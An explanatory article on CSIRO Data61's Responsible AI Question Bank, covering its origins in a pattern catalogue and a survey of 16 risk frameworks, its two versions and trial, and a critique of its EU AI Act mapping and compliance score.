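# The CSIRO Data61 Responsible AI Question Bank

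## Before the question bank: a catalogue of solutions and a survey of 16 frameworks, 2022 to early 2023

The Responsible AI Question Bank is a structured set of questions for finding the risks of an artificial intelligence system. Researchers at Data61, the data and digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation), built it in two main versions. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) presented the first, with 293 questions, and *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presented its successor, with 245. An organisation picks the questions that suit its project, puts them to the people who build or manage the system, and records the risks the answers reveal.

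Data61 was formed in 2016, when CSIRO's Digital Productivity flagship merged with National ICT Australia, according to the profile page *Data61*. Its research covers AI, robotics, cybersecurity and modelling, according to the Queensland Government's page *CSIRO Data61 Business Unit (Data61)*. The group behind the question bank publishes mostly in software engineering, and it accordingly treats ethics as something that engineers and managers have to specify, build, document and check.

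By "responsible AI" they mean developing and using AI systems so that individuals, groups and society benefit, with as little risk of bad consequences as possible. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, note that "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" mean much the same. Risk assessment is the work of identifying what could go wrong with a system and judging how likely and how serious it would be. In the 2023 paper on the bank, Lee and colleagues tied risk to principles: a risk arises where the development or use of a system fails to align with them. On that definition the choice of principles largely settles what an assessor will look for. Data61 chose the eight that the Australian government published in 2019:

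- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should leave people, their communities and the natural world better off.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights and dignity.
- Fairness: they should not discriminate against individuals or groups.
- Privacy protection and security: they should guard against data breaches and the misuse of data.
- Reliability and safety: they should work as intended, without unreasonable failures or accidents.
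- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for each phase of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The wording of the last three follows the Australian Government Architecture, a government site for digital policy. The principles were always voluntary, and the Australian Government's page *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* now describes them in the past tense. Data61 used them because they are similar enough to the many other lists of principles to represent those lists.

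### From principles to patterns

A developer who is told that a system should be fair does not yet know how to make it fair. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, complained that principles alone leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". Technical research had concentrated on algorithms for privacy and fairness, which suit mathematical treatment. When Lu and colleagues tabulated the responsible-AI tools of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon, they found that most dealt with the privacy, security, reliability, fairness or explainability of a model. Far fewer addressed accountability, contestability or human values. Yet problems can arise in any part of a system, including the parts that contain no AI, and at any stage of its development.

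Their remedy, first circulated in 2022, came from software engineering, where a "pattern" is a reusable solution to a recurring problem in a given context. They reviewed academic papers and "grey literature", the material that companies and governments publish outside journals. They searched five academic databases and the first ten pages of Google results for work up to the end of July 2022. They kept whatever offered a tool or a solution in governance, process or design, and left out papers that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. This gave 205 academic and 69 practitioner items. They counted the 13 tools they found on Microsoft's website as one item, so the practitioner total understates the amount of material.

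Solutions were then generalised into patterns. For example, a few papers protected privacy with federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its own data and sends only the updates to a central server, so "federated learner" was added to the catalogue. A solution could be included if somebody had proposed or used it, even without evidence that it reduced harm.

The catalogue has three groups of patterns. Governance patterns are arrangements for an industry, an organisation or a team. They include regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under relaxed rules, and fault tree analysis, a method of tracing failures back to their causes that Bell Laboratories introduced in 1962 for a missile launch system. Process patterns apply to stages of development. In one, the team writes acceptance criteria for each ethical requirement so that a person or machine can later check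 whether the system meets it. Product patterns are components to build into the system, such as a switch that lets a user turn off the AI part.

The number of patterns in the catalogue depends on the version. In February 2023, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023) counted 63 in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products), although their table lists only 21 product patterns. The September 2023 text of the catalogue describes 55 (24, 17 and 14). Seven product patterns in the February table are missing from the September text, and each serves a single principle (two fairness, two explanation and three privacy). They probably moved to the separate group of "principle-specific patterns" now in CSIRO's online edition, the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*.

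Every entry gives the context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses, meaning products or projects in which people have tried the idea. The chatbot paper adds fields for the people who would apply the pattern, the people it affects, the relevant principles and the life-cycle stage, so that a team facing a particular risk can narrow its search. The drawbacks field is the most useful departure from an ordinary checklist, because a fix often introduces a new risk.

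In that paper Lu and colleagues, who included staff of the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, followed a bank's chatbot from planning to monitoring and matched patterns to the risks at each stage. Risks at the planning stage include an offensive name or tone. One pattern they recommend for that stage is the ethical user story, a sentence written from the point of view of someone the system will serve. Their example is an indigenous customer who wants answers in English and in an indigenous language. The team turns this into a testable requirement that all responses come with several language options. The exercise illustrates the catalogue but consists of recommendations, and in September 2023 Lu and colleagues still listed validation of the catalogue in industrial projects among their plans.

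### One pattern in full: the ethical black box

The catalogue includes a recorder that logs an AI system's decisions for later inspection. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) had proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, arguing that the record would be critical to discovering why a robot had caused an accident, and so to establishing who was responsible. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the proposal to AI systems in general.

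Auditors examine a system in operation at regular intervals or after a serious failure or near miss, when they need to reconstruct how and why the incident happened. The solution is a component that continuously records sensor data, the system's internal state, its decisions, the behaviour of both the system and its operator, and the effects. In a self-driving car, this means logging the driver's behaviour as well as the software's. The catalogue adds the time and location of each record so that the data can serve as evidence. For the same reason, the 2022 paper specifies an immutable log, whose past entries nobody can alter. One place to keep it is a blockchain, a ledger shared by many parties.

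Lu and colleagues list accountability and traceability as benefits. Their table lists only "privacy" as the drawback, presumably because a minute-by-minute log of where a driver went and what she did is a store of personal data. The property that makes the log good evidence also makes it hard to erase. The related "global-view auditor" pattern addresses conflicting records. When two automated cars collide, each has a record of events from its own sensors, and the two may disagree. The auditor is a further component that checks the records for discrepancies, which may show where liability lies.

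The catalogue lists RoboTIPS, a project to develop black boxes for social robots, under known uses. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for such a device, which would securely record sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. The project and the draft standard are evidence that engineers can take the idea seriously, but not that it has settled a dispute.

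The entry also leaves the hardest decision, what to record, to the reader. Lu and colleagues concede that designing the recorder is difficult because someone must first identify which quantities matter ethically. Speed and braking are obvious candidates for a car, but it is much less clear what would count as a near miss for software that ranks job applicants, let alone what to log to explain one.

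Australia's Department of Finance names the catalogue among the publications behind the practices in the national framework for AI assurance in government. But a catalogue of remedies is of little help to a team that does not know which risks it has. The catalogue includes risk assessment as one of its governance patterns, and gives as the drawback that it is often a one-off exercise that relies on subjective judgement.

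Data61 had planned from early on to pair the catalogue with a risk assessment. CSIRO's project page *Operationalising Responsible AI* sets out four steps: assess a project's risks, recommend remedies from the catalogue, build tools to carry them out, and evaluate the result. The assessment would use a bank of questions, each labelled with who asks it, who answers it or passes a more detailed question down, which principle it concerns, and which stage of the system's life it applies to.

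### Sixteen frameworks and their gaps

Before writing its own questions, the group looked at existing ones. Xia and colleagues carried out a mapping study, a kind of review that classifies the work in a field without testing it. In November 2022 they searched academic databases and Google for methods of assessing AI risk, and kept only those with fairly concrete procedures. Lee and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that the search, together with following citations backwards and forwards, produced 63 studies. The team then scored academic papers on four quality criteria and practitioner documents on six, and dropped those with low totals.

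Sixteen frameworks remained, none of them academic. This was also deliberate, because Xia and colleagues wanted frameworks that were in use and judged that academic papers either discussed those same frameworks or lacked detail. Government agencies had published nine, and only one, Microsoft's, came from a company. Ten were first published or last revised in 2022.

The weakness that matters most for the later question bank is the lack of detail on mitigations, the steps to take once an assessor has found a risk. Only five of the sixteen frameworks specified them, seven mentioned mitigation without giving details, and four left it out. Only two frameworks raised the risks that remain after a mitigation or that the mitigation itself creates, and both did so briefly. The New South Wales framework covers them with the question "Are there any residual risks?"

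The 16 frameworks covered the eight principles unevenly. Eleven stated their guiding principles, and all eleven included wellbeing and human-centred values. Ten included fairness, nine privacy, eight accountability and only five contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision. The five frameworks that stated no principles may well contain a question about appeals without labelling it contestability.

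Thirteen of the frameworks have a step-by-step procedure, and all thirteen procedures are some form of questionnaire or checklist. Xia and colleagues warn that the assessor's own beliefs and experience can influence the answers. The European and Canadian tools calculate results automatically, but those results are still based on subjective answers. The size of the effect is unknown, because Xia and colleagues inferred the problem from the form of the questionnaires and did not have two assessors rate the same system.

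Many frameworks also did not show how their questions depended on one another, so a team may work through detailed questions that an earlier answer has made irrelevant. Only the European tool changed its later questions according to earlier answers. Only a Dutch government framework specified who should answer at which stage, and only a British data protection toolkit sorted its assessment by life-cycle stage in any detail. None of the sixteen listed the data, tools or money needed for each step.

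These counts come from a careful but small exercise in which two researchers extracted the data independently and resolved their differences by discussion. One author assigned the scores that determined what was "concrete" enough to include, and two others reviewed them. The search could not cover frameworks that companies keep private.

### "Concrete and connected"

Xia and colleagues called for assessments that would be both concrete and connected, and they were careful about what counted as concrete. A question that seems definite to a manager may be useless to a programmer. It is also easy to make an assessment look concrete when it isn't. One way is to state that AI risks exist and that organisations must identify, document and mitigate them. Another is to divide a problem into kinds, such as bias from data and bias from algorithms, without offering a remedy for either. A third is to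 refer the reader to an older framework that wasn't written for AI.

According to Xia and colleagues, a broad question can still be a good one if it has connectedness and clarity. Connectedness means that the broad question leads to more specific ones. For example, a board may want to know whether the company could explain an accident. That question is too vague for an engineer, but it becomes answerable if a manager below the board can ask whether the system keeps a log, and a developer below the manager can show what the log records and how long it lasts. Clarity means that the board knows who did the checking, by what method and with what resources, and has grounds for trusting them, even if it does not understand the log.

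From this, Xia and colleagues derived a list of requirements. Questions should be layered according to their dependencies. Assessment should lead to mitigation, using reusable remedies with documented pros and cons. The framework should cover all the principles, stakeholders and life-cycle stages, and organisations should be able to adapt it to their sector, region and existing risk procedures. The catalogue already offered remedies in the right form. The layered questions did not exist yet, but Xia and colleagues say at the end of their paper that they are developing them. Their list is therefore better read as the specification for a product already under way than as a neutral standard that the product later met.

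### The five source frameworks

The team took its questions from five of the sixteen frameworks instead of writing them from scratch. In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues say they chose these five for their global recognition, their inclusion of risk assessment questions, and their representation of different regions and industry leaders.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for any sector, organised under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It was still in its second draft when Xia and colleagues studied it. An expert group of the European Commission wrote the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that turns the Commission's earlier ethics guidelines into steps an organisation can take.

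Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a government questionnaire about automated decision systems, especially in public services. It produces risk and mitigation scores and an overall impact level. The AI Assurance Framework of New South Wales, Australia, covers AI in the state's own services, and state agencies must apply it to the systems they develop. The state has since renamed it the AI Assessment Framework and now classes solutions based on generative AI as "elevated risk". Development teams use Microsoft's impact assessment guide and template from the earliest design stage to set out a system's stakeholders, intended benefits and possible harms.

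The table shows how Xia and colleagues classified the five as they stood in late 2022.

| Framework | Form | Mitigations | Contestability among its stated principles | Life-cycle stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | General guidance | Included, not specified | Yes | All |
| ALTAI | Interactive online checklist | Specified | Yes | All |
| Canada | Interactive online questionnaire | Specified | States no principles | Planning, design, testing |
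| New South Wales | Questionnaire in a report | Included, not specified | No | All |
| Microsoft | Self-assessment template | None | Yes | Not specified |

The three criteria favour prominent frameworks over those with the qualities the mapping study had found lacking. The five selected frameworks exclude the Dutch framework that assigns questions to particular people and the British toolkit that arranges them by stage. They also cover a narrower range of regions than the third criterion suggests. Two are American, and the others are Canadian, European and Australian. Singapore's framework, the only Asian one of the sixteen, is not included.

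NIST's framework doesn't fit the second criterion well, because it consists mainly of desired outcomes and general approaches. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that they inferred some of the more detailed questions from high-level frameworks. Some of the bank's questions are therefore Data61's interpretation of a source, even where the label names someone else.

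## The first version and its trial on eight research projects, 2023

Vera Liao and colleagues had already published a question bank in 2020, but it dealt only with transparency and explainability. The US Department of Energy had a playbook of AI risks and remedies, but it did not connect them to other standards. Lee and colleagues designed QB4AIRA, the first version of their bank, to cover all eight principles with questions from frameworks that organisations already knew.

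### From 382 questions to 293

The team extracted 382 questions from the five source frameworks, then merged and refined them over several rounds until 293 remained. This 23% reduction is modest for five documents about much the same dangers, and some near-duplicates survived. One question, under accountability, is whether the project team has ensured that the system's processes are traceable and logged. Another, under transparency, is whether the project team has measures to ensure traceability. Both come from the European checklist, ALTAI, and a project that kept no logs would do badly on both. Lee and colleagues give no rule for deciding when two questions were similar enough to merge.

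The team then sorted the questions under the eight principles and looked for themes within each using concept mapping, a technique for grouping related ideas that William Trochim had described in 1989 as an aid to planning and evaluation. This produced 31 categories, each under a single principle, and 68 sub-categories. Accountability, for example, has a category for auditability, which is split into logging and independent audits. It also has categories for redress for people who suffer harm and for trade-offs between competing interests.

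| Principle | Questions | Categories | Sub-categories | Source frameworks drawn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 71 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Reliability and safety | 49 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Privacy protection and security | 46 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 38 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Accountability | 36 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 30 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-centred values | 19 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
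| Contestability | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 293 | 31 | 68 | |

Almost a quarter of the questions are under wellbeing, while four are under contestability. The gap probably comes from the sixteen frameworks in the earlier survey, few of which named contestability as a principle. It looks slightly larger than it is because the bank puts questions about redress under accountability, though a reader might expect them under contestability.

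Lee and colleagues drew the themes as a map, with a circle for each sub-category. Each circle shows the number of questions, and its outline is thicker the more source frameworks address that theme. They suggest that circles with thicker outlines deserve more attention and that circles with many questions contain more potential risks. The first suggestion is a reasonable rough guide, although frameworks may copy one another. The second is hard to accept because the number of questions depends on how finely the writers of a framework divided their subject. If the number of questions measured risk, wellbeing would hold nearly eighteen times as much risk as contestability.

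Each of the 382 original questions has an internal ID, which the team uses to record its source framework. Each of the 293 refined questions has a global ID, which outside users and software use to refer to it. If the team merges questions about documentation from two frameworks, for example, the merged question gets one global ID, but the internal IDs still lead back to both originals, so anyone can check the merged wording against them.

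Lee and colleagues print 21 example questions from three of the principles, and 14 of them are labelled as coming from ALTAI. If the rest of the bank is similar, it is largely a European checklist with an Australian structure and additions from elsewhere.

### Three levels and an order of asking

A project team is unlikely to answer all 293 questions, so each question is assigned a level. Level 1 questions are broad and meant for executives, level 2 questions are for senior managers and others who oversee AI projects, and level 3 questions are for practitioners who need the technical detail.

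Lee and colleagues give an example about explainability. An executive gets the level 1 question, "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" A manager can learn little from that question about how the team is building the system, so managers get a level 2 question, "Do you design the AI system with interpretability in mind from the start?" At level 3, the developers have to say whether they researched and tried to use "the simplest and most interpretable model possible". The group had called for this layering in its earlier survey.

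However, the level represents both how important a question is and how detailed it is, and these do not always match. A narrow technical question may matter most in a particular project, but an assessor who stops at level 1 to save time will never reach it. Contestability also has too few questions for the scheme to work properly. It has four questions in two categories, so at most one category could have a question at every level.

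Lee and colleagues order the questions with what they call a decision tree. It is a fixed sequence of questions, with points at which the assessor may go deeper or move on. In statistics, the term usually means a model that an algorithm learns from data, for instance to predict which patients will recover. The tutorial they cite is about that method, but their own tree involves no learning.

The order follows preorder traversal, a computer science method that visits each point before anything beneath it and finishes everything beneath it before moving sideways. In the explainability branch, it works as follows.

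1. The assessor decides which principles apply to the project. Suppose that transparency and explainability is one of them.
2. She turns to a category under that principle, here explainability, and asks its level 1 question about whether users can understand the outcome.
3. She decides whether to leave the category or to continue through it. If she continues, she asks the level 2 question about designing for interpretability.
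4. She asks the level 3 question beneath it, about choosing a simple model, before any other level 2 question.
5. When the category has no more questions, she moves to the next one, such as communication, which includes a question about telling users the reasons for an outcome.

Lee and colleagues do not say which answers should lead the assessor to ask further questions at step 3, or how the detailed answers should affect the broad one. If an executive says that users can understand the outcome, and a developer then admits that nobody considered a simpler model, the assessor has to work out for herself how this affects the executive's answer.

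The prescribed order is also difficult to use in practice because each category runs from an executive's question to a developer's, and the next starts again with an executive's. Either everyone being questioned has to attend the same meeting or the assessor has to rearrange the questions by audience.

### Eight projects, 90 minutes each

In January and February 2023, the team tried its questions on eight AI projects inside a national research organisation. Most were research projects in which AI was one component. One was building a design tool for AI, and another used AI to discover drugs. All were at an early stage, which Lee and colleagues considered an ideal time to introduce good practice.

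The team first designed a risk register, a table with a row for each risk and columns for its identifier, category, title, description, causes and interview questions. Most of the questions came from the bank. An assessor then interviewed one to four people from each project for about an hour and a half, while one or two observers sat in.

According to Lee and colleagues' fuller 2024 account, the assessor asked three to five questions for each principle, and the team rated the risks on a 3×3 matrix of impact and probability. The team left level 3 questions for a second round of interviews, so it was in effect working level by level, which is easier to schedule than the prescribed order.

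Accountability had the most medium and high risks, and contestability was among the principles with the fewest. Two of the eight projects stood out for high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency. The assessment revealed an intellectual-property risk that the drug-discovery project's team had overlooked.

The high score for accountability may reflect the projects' early stage as much as their conduct. Many of the sample questions under that principle are about whether a mechanism exists, such as an audit trail, a route to redress or a record of trade-offs. A project in its first months will often have to answer "not yet". The score for contestability could be low for a related reason, since nobody can challenge the decisions of a system that has not yet made any about people. Assessing the same projects again a year or two later would have helped to separate their risks from the effects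 of their stage.

Participants found the questions useful for identifying risks but too numerous, and some did not apply to their project's current stage. They recommended sorting the questions by stage of development. Lee and colleagues add that an hour and a half was not enough time, that giving each principle the same amount of time did not work, and that the questions fitted research projects poorly.

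The last complaint is understandable, because several questions concern users or the conditions in which the system will run, and a research team may not know either. Giving each principle equal time was also a poor fit, because the number of questions varied widely between principles. With at most five questions per principle, an assessor could ask every question on contestability but no more than 7% of those on wellbeing.

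### How much the trial can support

The first round had three to five questions for each of eight principles, or 24 to 40 in total, which is 8% to 14% of the bank's 293 questions. Over 90 minutes, that is roughly two to four minutes per question. At the same pace, the full bank would take 11 to 18 hours. The people who complained about too many questions had therefore probably heard only a small part of them.

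Lee and colleagues never intended anyone to ask all the questions, so this is not necessarily a fault. They introduced the levels because asking every question might not be feasible. They argue that an assessor can draw a manageable interview from a large bank, use it on projects as different as a design tool and a drug-discovery system, and produce a register of rated risks. The trial supports this limited claim. They also reported the criticisms and planned changes in response.

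The trial is much weaker evidence that the bank is good at finding risks. Merging five frameworks is worth the trouble only if the result does better than one of the five on its own, and the trial didn't test this. The team could have assessed some of the projects with ALTAI or the New South Wales questionnaire and compared the registers. Without that comparison, the discovery of the overlooked intellectual-property risk is encouraging but hard to interpret. A shorter questionnaire or an hour and a half of conversation with an attentive outsider might also have revealed it.

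The trial also did not measure how many risks the interviews missed, which is hard to do because nobody has a complete list of a project's risks. It is easier to count the risks that an assessment adds to those a team already knows about. *ESR* (2021) describes an "Ethics and Society Review" of AI research proposals, in which researchers wrote down the risks they saw in their own projects before a panel commented. On 26 of 35 projects, the panel raised ethical issues that the researchers had not discussed. This figure does not show whether the issues were serious, but it separates the panel's contribution from the researchers' own. The Data61 trial produced one clear example of a risk that a project team had not already identified, but it did not count such risks.

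Agreement between assessors would have been even easier to measure, because one or two observers were already at each interview. If they had filled in the matrix separately, the team would have learned whether two people who heard the same answers gave the same ratings. The group had warned in its own survey that an assessor's beliefs could affect the result, and in 2023 Lee and colleagues still listed ways of "avoiding subjective decision-making" as future work. Results could also vary because another assessor might have picked a different set of 24 to 40 questions.

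The assessors also came from the team that wrote the bank. They knew what each question was meant to uncover and could rephrase it when an interviewee looked puzzled. Most organisations that adopt the bank will lack that advantage because their assessors will have only the written questions.

The trial may not have tested the bank in its published form. Lee and colleagues describe the trial's register using 26 categories, but the first version of the bank had 31. The interviews took place some months before the first paper came out in May 2023, so the team may have used an earlier draft. Or it may have re-sorted the results later under revised themes. Either way, the results by category do not correspond neatly to the 293 questions.

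### A chatbot and the missing metrics

The other case study in the 2023 paper covered the Smart Risk Assessment Tool, a prototype chatbot that answered questions about AI risk. Its developers had analysed several hundred AI incidents and organised them as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and used ChatGPT to generate the replies. The prototype included some questions from the bank to show stakeholders how a self-assessment might work.

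The study consisted mostly of a meeting in which the bank's creators and the chatbot's developers discussed how the tool might use the three levels to suit its questions to the user, and the tree to choose the next question. Lee and colleagues report no test with users, so the prototype is not evidence that a chatbot can assess risks. The prototype was useful mainly because it showed that the bank lacked concrete metrics, measurable quantities for judging the risks, which the developers also wanted.

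A human assessor can work without metrics for a while. One of the bank's questions is whether the team has measures to ensure that its data is comprehensive and up to date. If a developer says "yes" without much conviction, an experienced interviewer will ask how old the data is and form an opinion. Software needs some definition of "up to date" before it can do the same. Software also has to handle questions that take different forms. "Yes" is the reassuring answer to many of them, but "yes" to a Microsoft question about whether any uses of the system face legal restrictions is a reason to look further. Other questions are about the "extent" of a risk and can't be answered yes or no.

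Lee and colleagues accepted the criticism and listed metrics as future work, along with stage-specific questions and material from the EU AI Act and an international standard on AI risk. They published an article on the first version in the journal *IEEE Software* in May 2025, nine months after releasing its successor. CSIRO's project page, *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment*, lists both papers and offers an interactive version that lets users filter the questions by life-cycle phase, as the trial participants had wanted.

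## The 2024 version and its mapping to the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 and NIST

Lee and colleagues' August 2024 version keeps Australia's eight principles as its headings. Each principle now opens with a single broad "principle question", which investors had asked for. The question bank has 26 categories, 65 sub-categories and 245 sub-questions below the 8 principle questions. Each sub-question has labels for its level, the life-cycle stage at which to ask it, and the framework, law or standard it came from.

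The stage label is probably the most useful of the three for a working team, because an assessor can postpone questions about audit trails and redress until there is something to audit.

The new total of 26 categories matches the number reported for the eight-project trial, so the team probably re-sorted the old results under the new themes.

| Principle | First version (2023) | 2024 version | Change |
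|---|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 71 | 14 | −57 |
| Accountability | 36 | 57 | +21 |
| Contestability | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The other five principles together | 182 | 170 | −12 |
| Total | 293 | 245 | −48 |

The number of wellbeing questions fell by about four-fifths in fifteen months, a proportionally larger drop than in the bank as a whole. Their share of the total went from almost a quarter to about 6%. Lee and colleagues give no specific reason, but they may have merged questions about harm to different groups or moved some of them to other principles. The risks to wellbeing can hardly have fallen that much, which is a further reason not to read the number of questions as a measure of risk.

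The growth in accountability is easier to understand, since the two new sources, a law and a management standard, deal largely with documents, responsibilities and oversight, and questions about those belong under accountability. Contestability stayed at four because few of the source frameworks include questions about it.

### How much of the list is public

Tracing these shifts question by question requires the full list, but the 2024 paper prints only samples, and CSIRO's project page has no numbered list of all 245 questions. The page links to the papers and mentions an interactive version with filters for life-cycle phase, risk category and evaluation method, but doesn't state how many questions that version contains. CSIRO also publishes a selection of the questions in spreadsheet templates for investors, which are part of a framework that draws on the bank and are available under a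 Creative Commons licence.

Published question counts don't reliably show which bank or version was used. Slides from CSIRO (2025) advertise "300+ questions" but link to the 2023 paper, which has 293. A separate Data61 bank on diversity and inclusion has 253 questions, the same total as the 2024 version if its 8 principle questions are added to the other 245. *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026) publishes a sample of 25 questions from the diversity and inclusion bank and directs readers to the researchers for the rest. An organisation that reports using "the CSIRO question bank" should therefore name the version and keep a copy of the questions it asked.

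### Turning a law and a standard into questions

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system, and some fall on deployers, the organisations that use it. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, but they must comply with the Act if their systems are within its scope.

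For both documents, one researcher extracted the requirements and three others checked them. The Act gave 25 requirements and 10 new questions, and the standard gave 30 requirements and 22 new questions. This division of labour saves effort, but it catches misstated requirements better than missing ones, because a checker has to read the original document herself to notice an omission.

Covering the EU AI Act required far fewer new questions, relative to its length, than covering ISO 42001. This is to be expected, since the bank's first version relied on ALTAI, the European Commission's own checklist, and ALTAI and the Act have many of the same origins. The bank had more gaps to fill for ISO 42001 because the five original frameworks mostly concern a particular system or project, while a management standard concerns the organisation around it.

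Project staff may also find some of the new questions hard to answer. A developer who can explain how her team tested a model may not know whether senior management reviews its AI policy, or who would decide to pay for more staff. To get usable answers about ISO 42001, an assessor will have to interview someone outside the project, and can then reuse those answers for every other project in the organisation.

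If the 245 questions include the 32 new ones, only 213 remain from the first version's 293. The team would then have merged or dropped at least 80 older questions, about 27%, compared with 23% when it first combined the five frameworks.

### Two meanings of "mapped"

Lee and colleagues connect the bank to NIST's framework and to the EU AI Act, but the connections run in opposite directions, and the NIST one is easy to overinterpret.

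Lee and colleagues linked the question bank to NIST by labelling individual questions. In the first version, they gave the label "NIST" to a question about how much risk arises when a team documents its performance targets or trade-offs poorly or not at all. The label shows only where they found the idea. Even many questions with that label would not show that the bank covers NIST's framework, because they could all come from the same few pages.

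For the EU AI Act, the team listed the requirements and matched each one to questions in the bank, so a requirement with no matching question would reveal a gap. To do the same for NIST, someone would have to list every outcome in the framework, look for a question that addresses each, and publish the outcomes that had none. Until then, a company can truthfully state that some of its questions came from NIST, but it can't infer from the labels that it has followed NIST's guidance.

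The labels also contain at least one inconsistency. Lee and colleagues credit the contestability questions to the Canadian and New South Wales frameworks in their text, but to Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and NIST in their table of sample questions. The slip is small because the principle has only four questions, though an outsider who wanted to check them would not know which document to consult.

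Even a complete table of requirements doesn't show how well each question fits its requirement. For example, the Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. An assessor might check this with the bank's older question about whether the team has measures to ensure traceability, but a team that keeps careful notes by hand could truthfully answer "yes" without meeting the requirement. Someone needs to compare the question and the legal requirement sentence by sentence before using one in place of the other.

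### The compliance score

For high-risk systems, Lee and colleagues go a step further and turn the answers into a number. The score uses 21 questions:

S = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w₂₁Q₂₁

Here Q is 1 if the answer to a question is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and w is the question's weight. Lee and colleagues set every weight to 1, so S is the number of "yes" answers. A system with the full 21 points is compliant, one between a threshold T and 21 is partly compliant, and one below T is non-compliant.

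As printed, the sum runs only from 1 to 10. This must be a mistake, since ten answers could never add up to 21 and no system could be fully compliant. Ten is also the number of new questions from the Act, so the limit may be left over from a draft that scored only those.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives no points for questions that don't apply. Suppose a company develops a recruitment tool and answers "yes" to 19 questions and "not applicable" to 2, perhaps because one concerns sensitive data the tool never uses and the other an outside assessment it doesn't need. The tool meets every duty that applies to it, but it scores 19 and is classed as only partly compliant. If the company had chosen a threshold of 20, the same tool would be non-compliant.

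Dividing by the number of questions that apply repairs this:

S* = (number of "yes" answers) ÷ (number of applicable questions)

The recruitment tool now scores 19 ÷ 19, or 100%. Comparing it with two other imaginary systems shows what the original formula hides.

| System | Yes | No | Not applicable | Original score | Share of applicable duties met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 19 ÷ 19 = 100% |
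| B | 19 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 19 ÷ 21 = 90% |
| C | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 ÷ 21 = 95% |

The original score can't distinguish A, which breaks no rule, from B, which breaks two. It also ranks C, which is in breach, above A. (If the weights are unequal, the repair divides by the total weight of the applicable questions instead.) With the repair, a team may be tempted to raise its score by changing an awkward "no" to "not applicable", so an assessor would have to ask for a reason each time and write it in the risk register.

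Lee and colleagues let the user set the threshold, T. That is reasonable for an organisation that wants an internal warning, but two companies with identical answers can report different results. A regulator or customer who hears that a system is "partly compliant" learns very little without knowing T.

The division also doesn't fix the equal weights. System C's score of 95% looks good, but the missing 5% could be human oversight of a system that decides who gets a loan. Giving oversight a weight of 5 wouldn't solve this, because a weighted sum still lets good answers elsewhere make up for a bad one. The law doesn't let a provider offset a lack of oversight with excellent documentation.

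Scoring would follow the law more closely if any "no" to an applicable duty meant that the system did not yet comply. The percentage would still be useful for tracking a team's progress. The top band in effect already applies this rule, since a system reaches 21 only with a "yes" to every question. The problem is the middle band, which has no counterpart in the Act and gives a reassuring name to a system that may be breaking it.

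### What has changed in the Act

The mapping uses the Act's 2024 text. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's article-by-article account, lists eleven changes, several of which affect duties that the bank covers.

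| Subject | 2024 text | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Narrow legal basis in Article 10(5) | Broader legal basis in a new Article 4a |
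| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | No transition period for existing systems | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |
| Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems | No fixed codes for what each may assess | New list of codes ties each body to particular types of system |

The new dates change what the compliance score means more than what it covers. In December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone, so a recruitment tool with a low score is unready for the end of 2027, but its provider is not yet in breach of those duties. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and notified bodies were not ready, so a team answering the bank's questions now may also lack the detailed standards it needs to judge whether a "yes" answer is good enough.

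Some duties in the mapping are not delayed. The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that these include the duties of companies whose systems interact directly with people. So a team with a customer-service chatbot can't put off the question about telling users that they are dealing with a machine. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single score, because the score combines answers about current law with answers about law that won't apply for a year or more. Adding a column with each duty's start date would be an easy fix.

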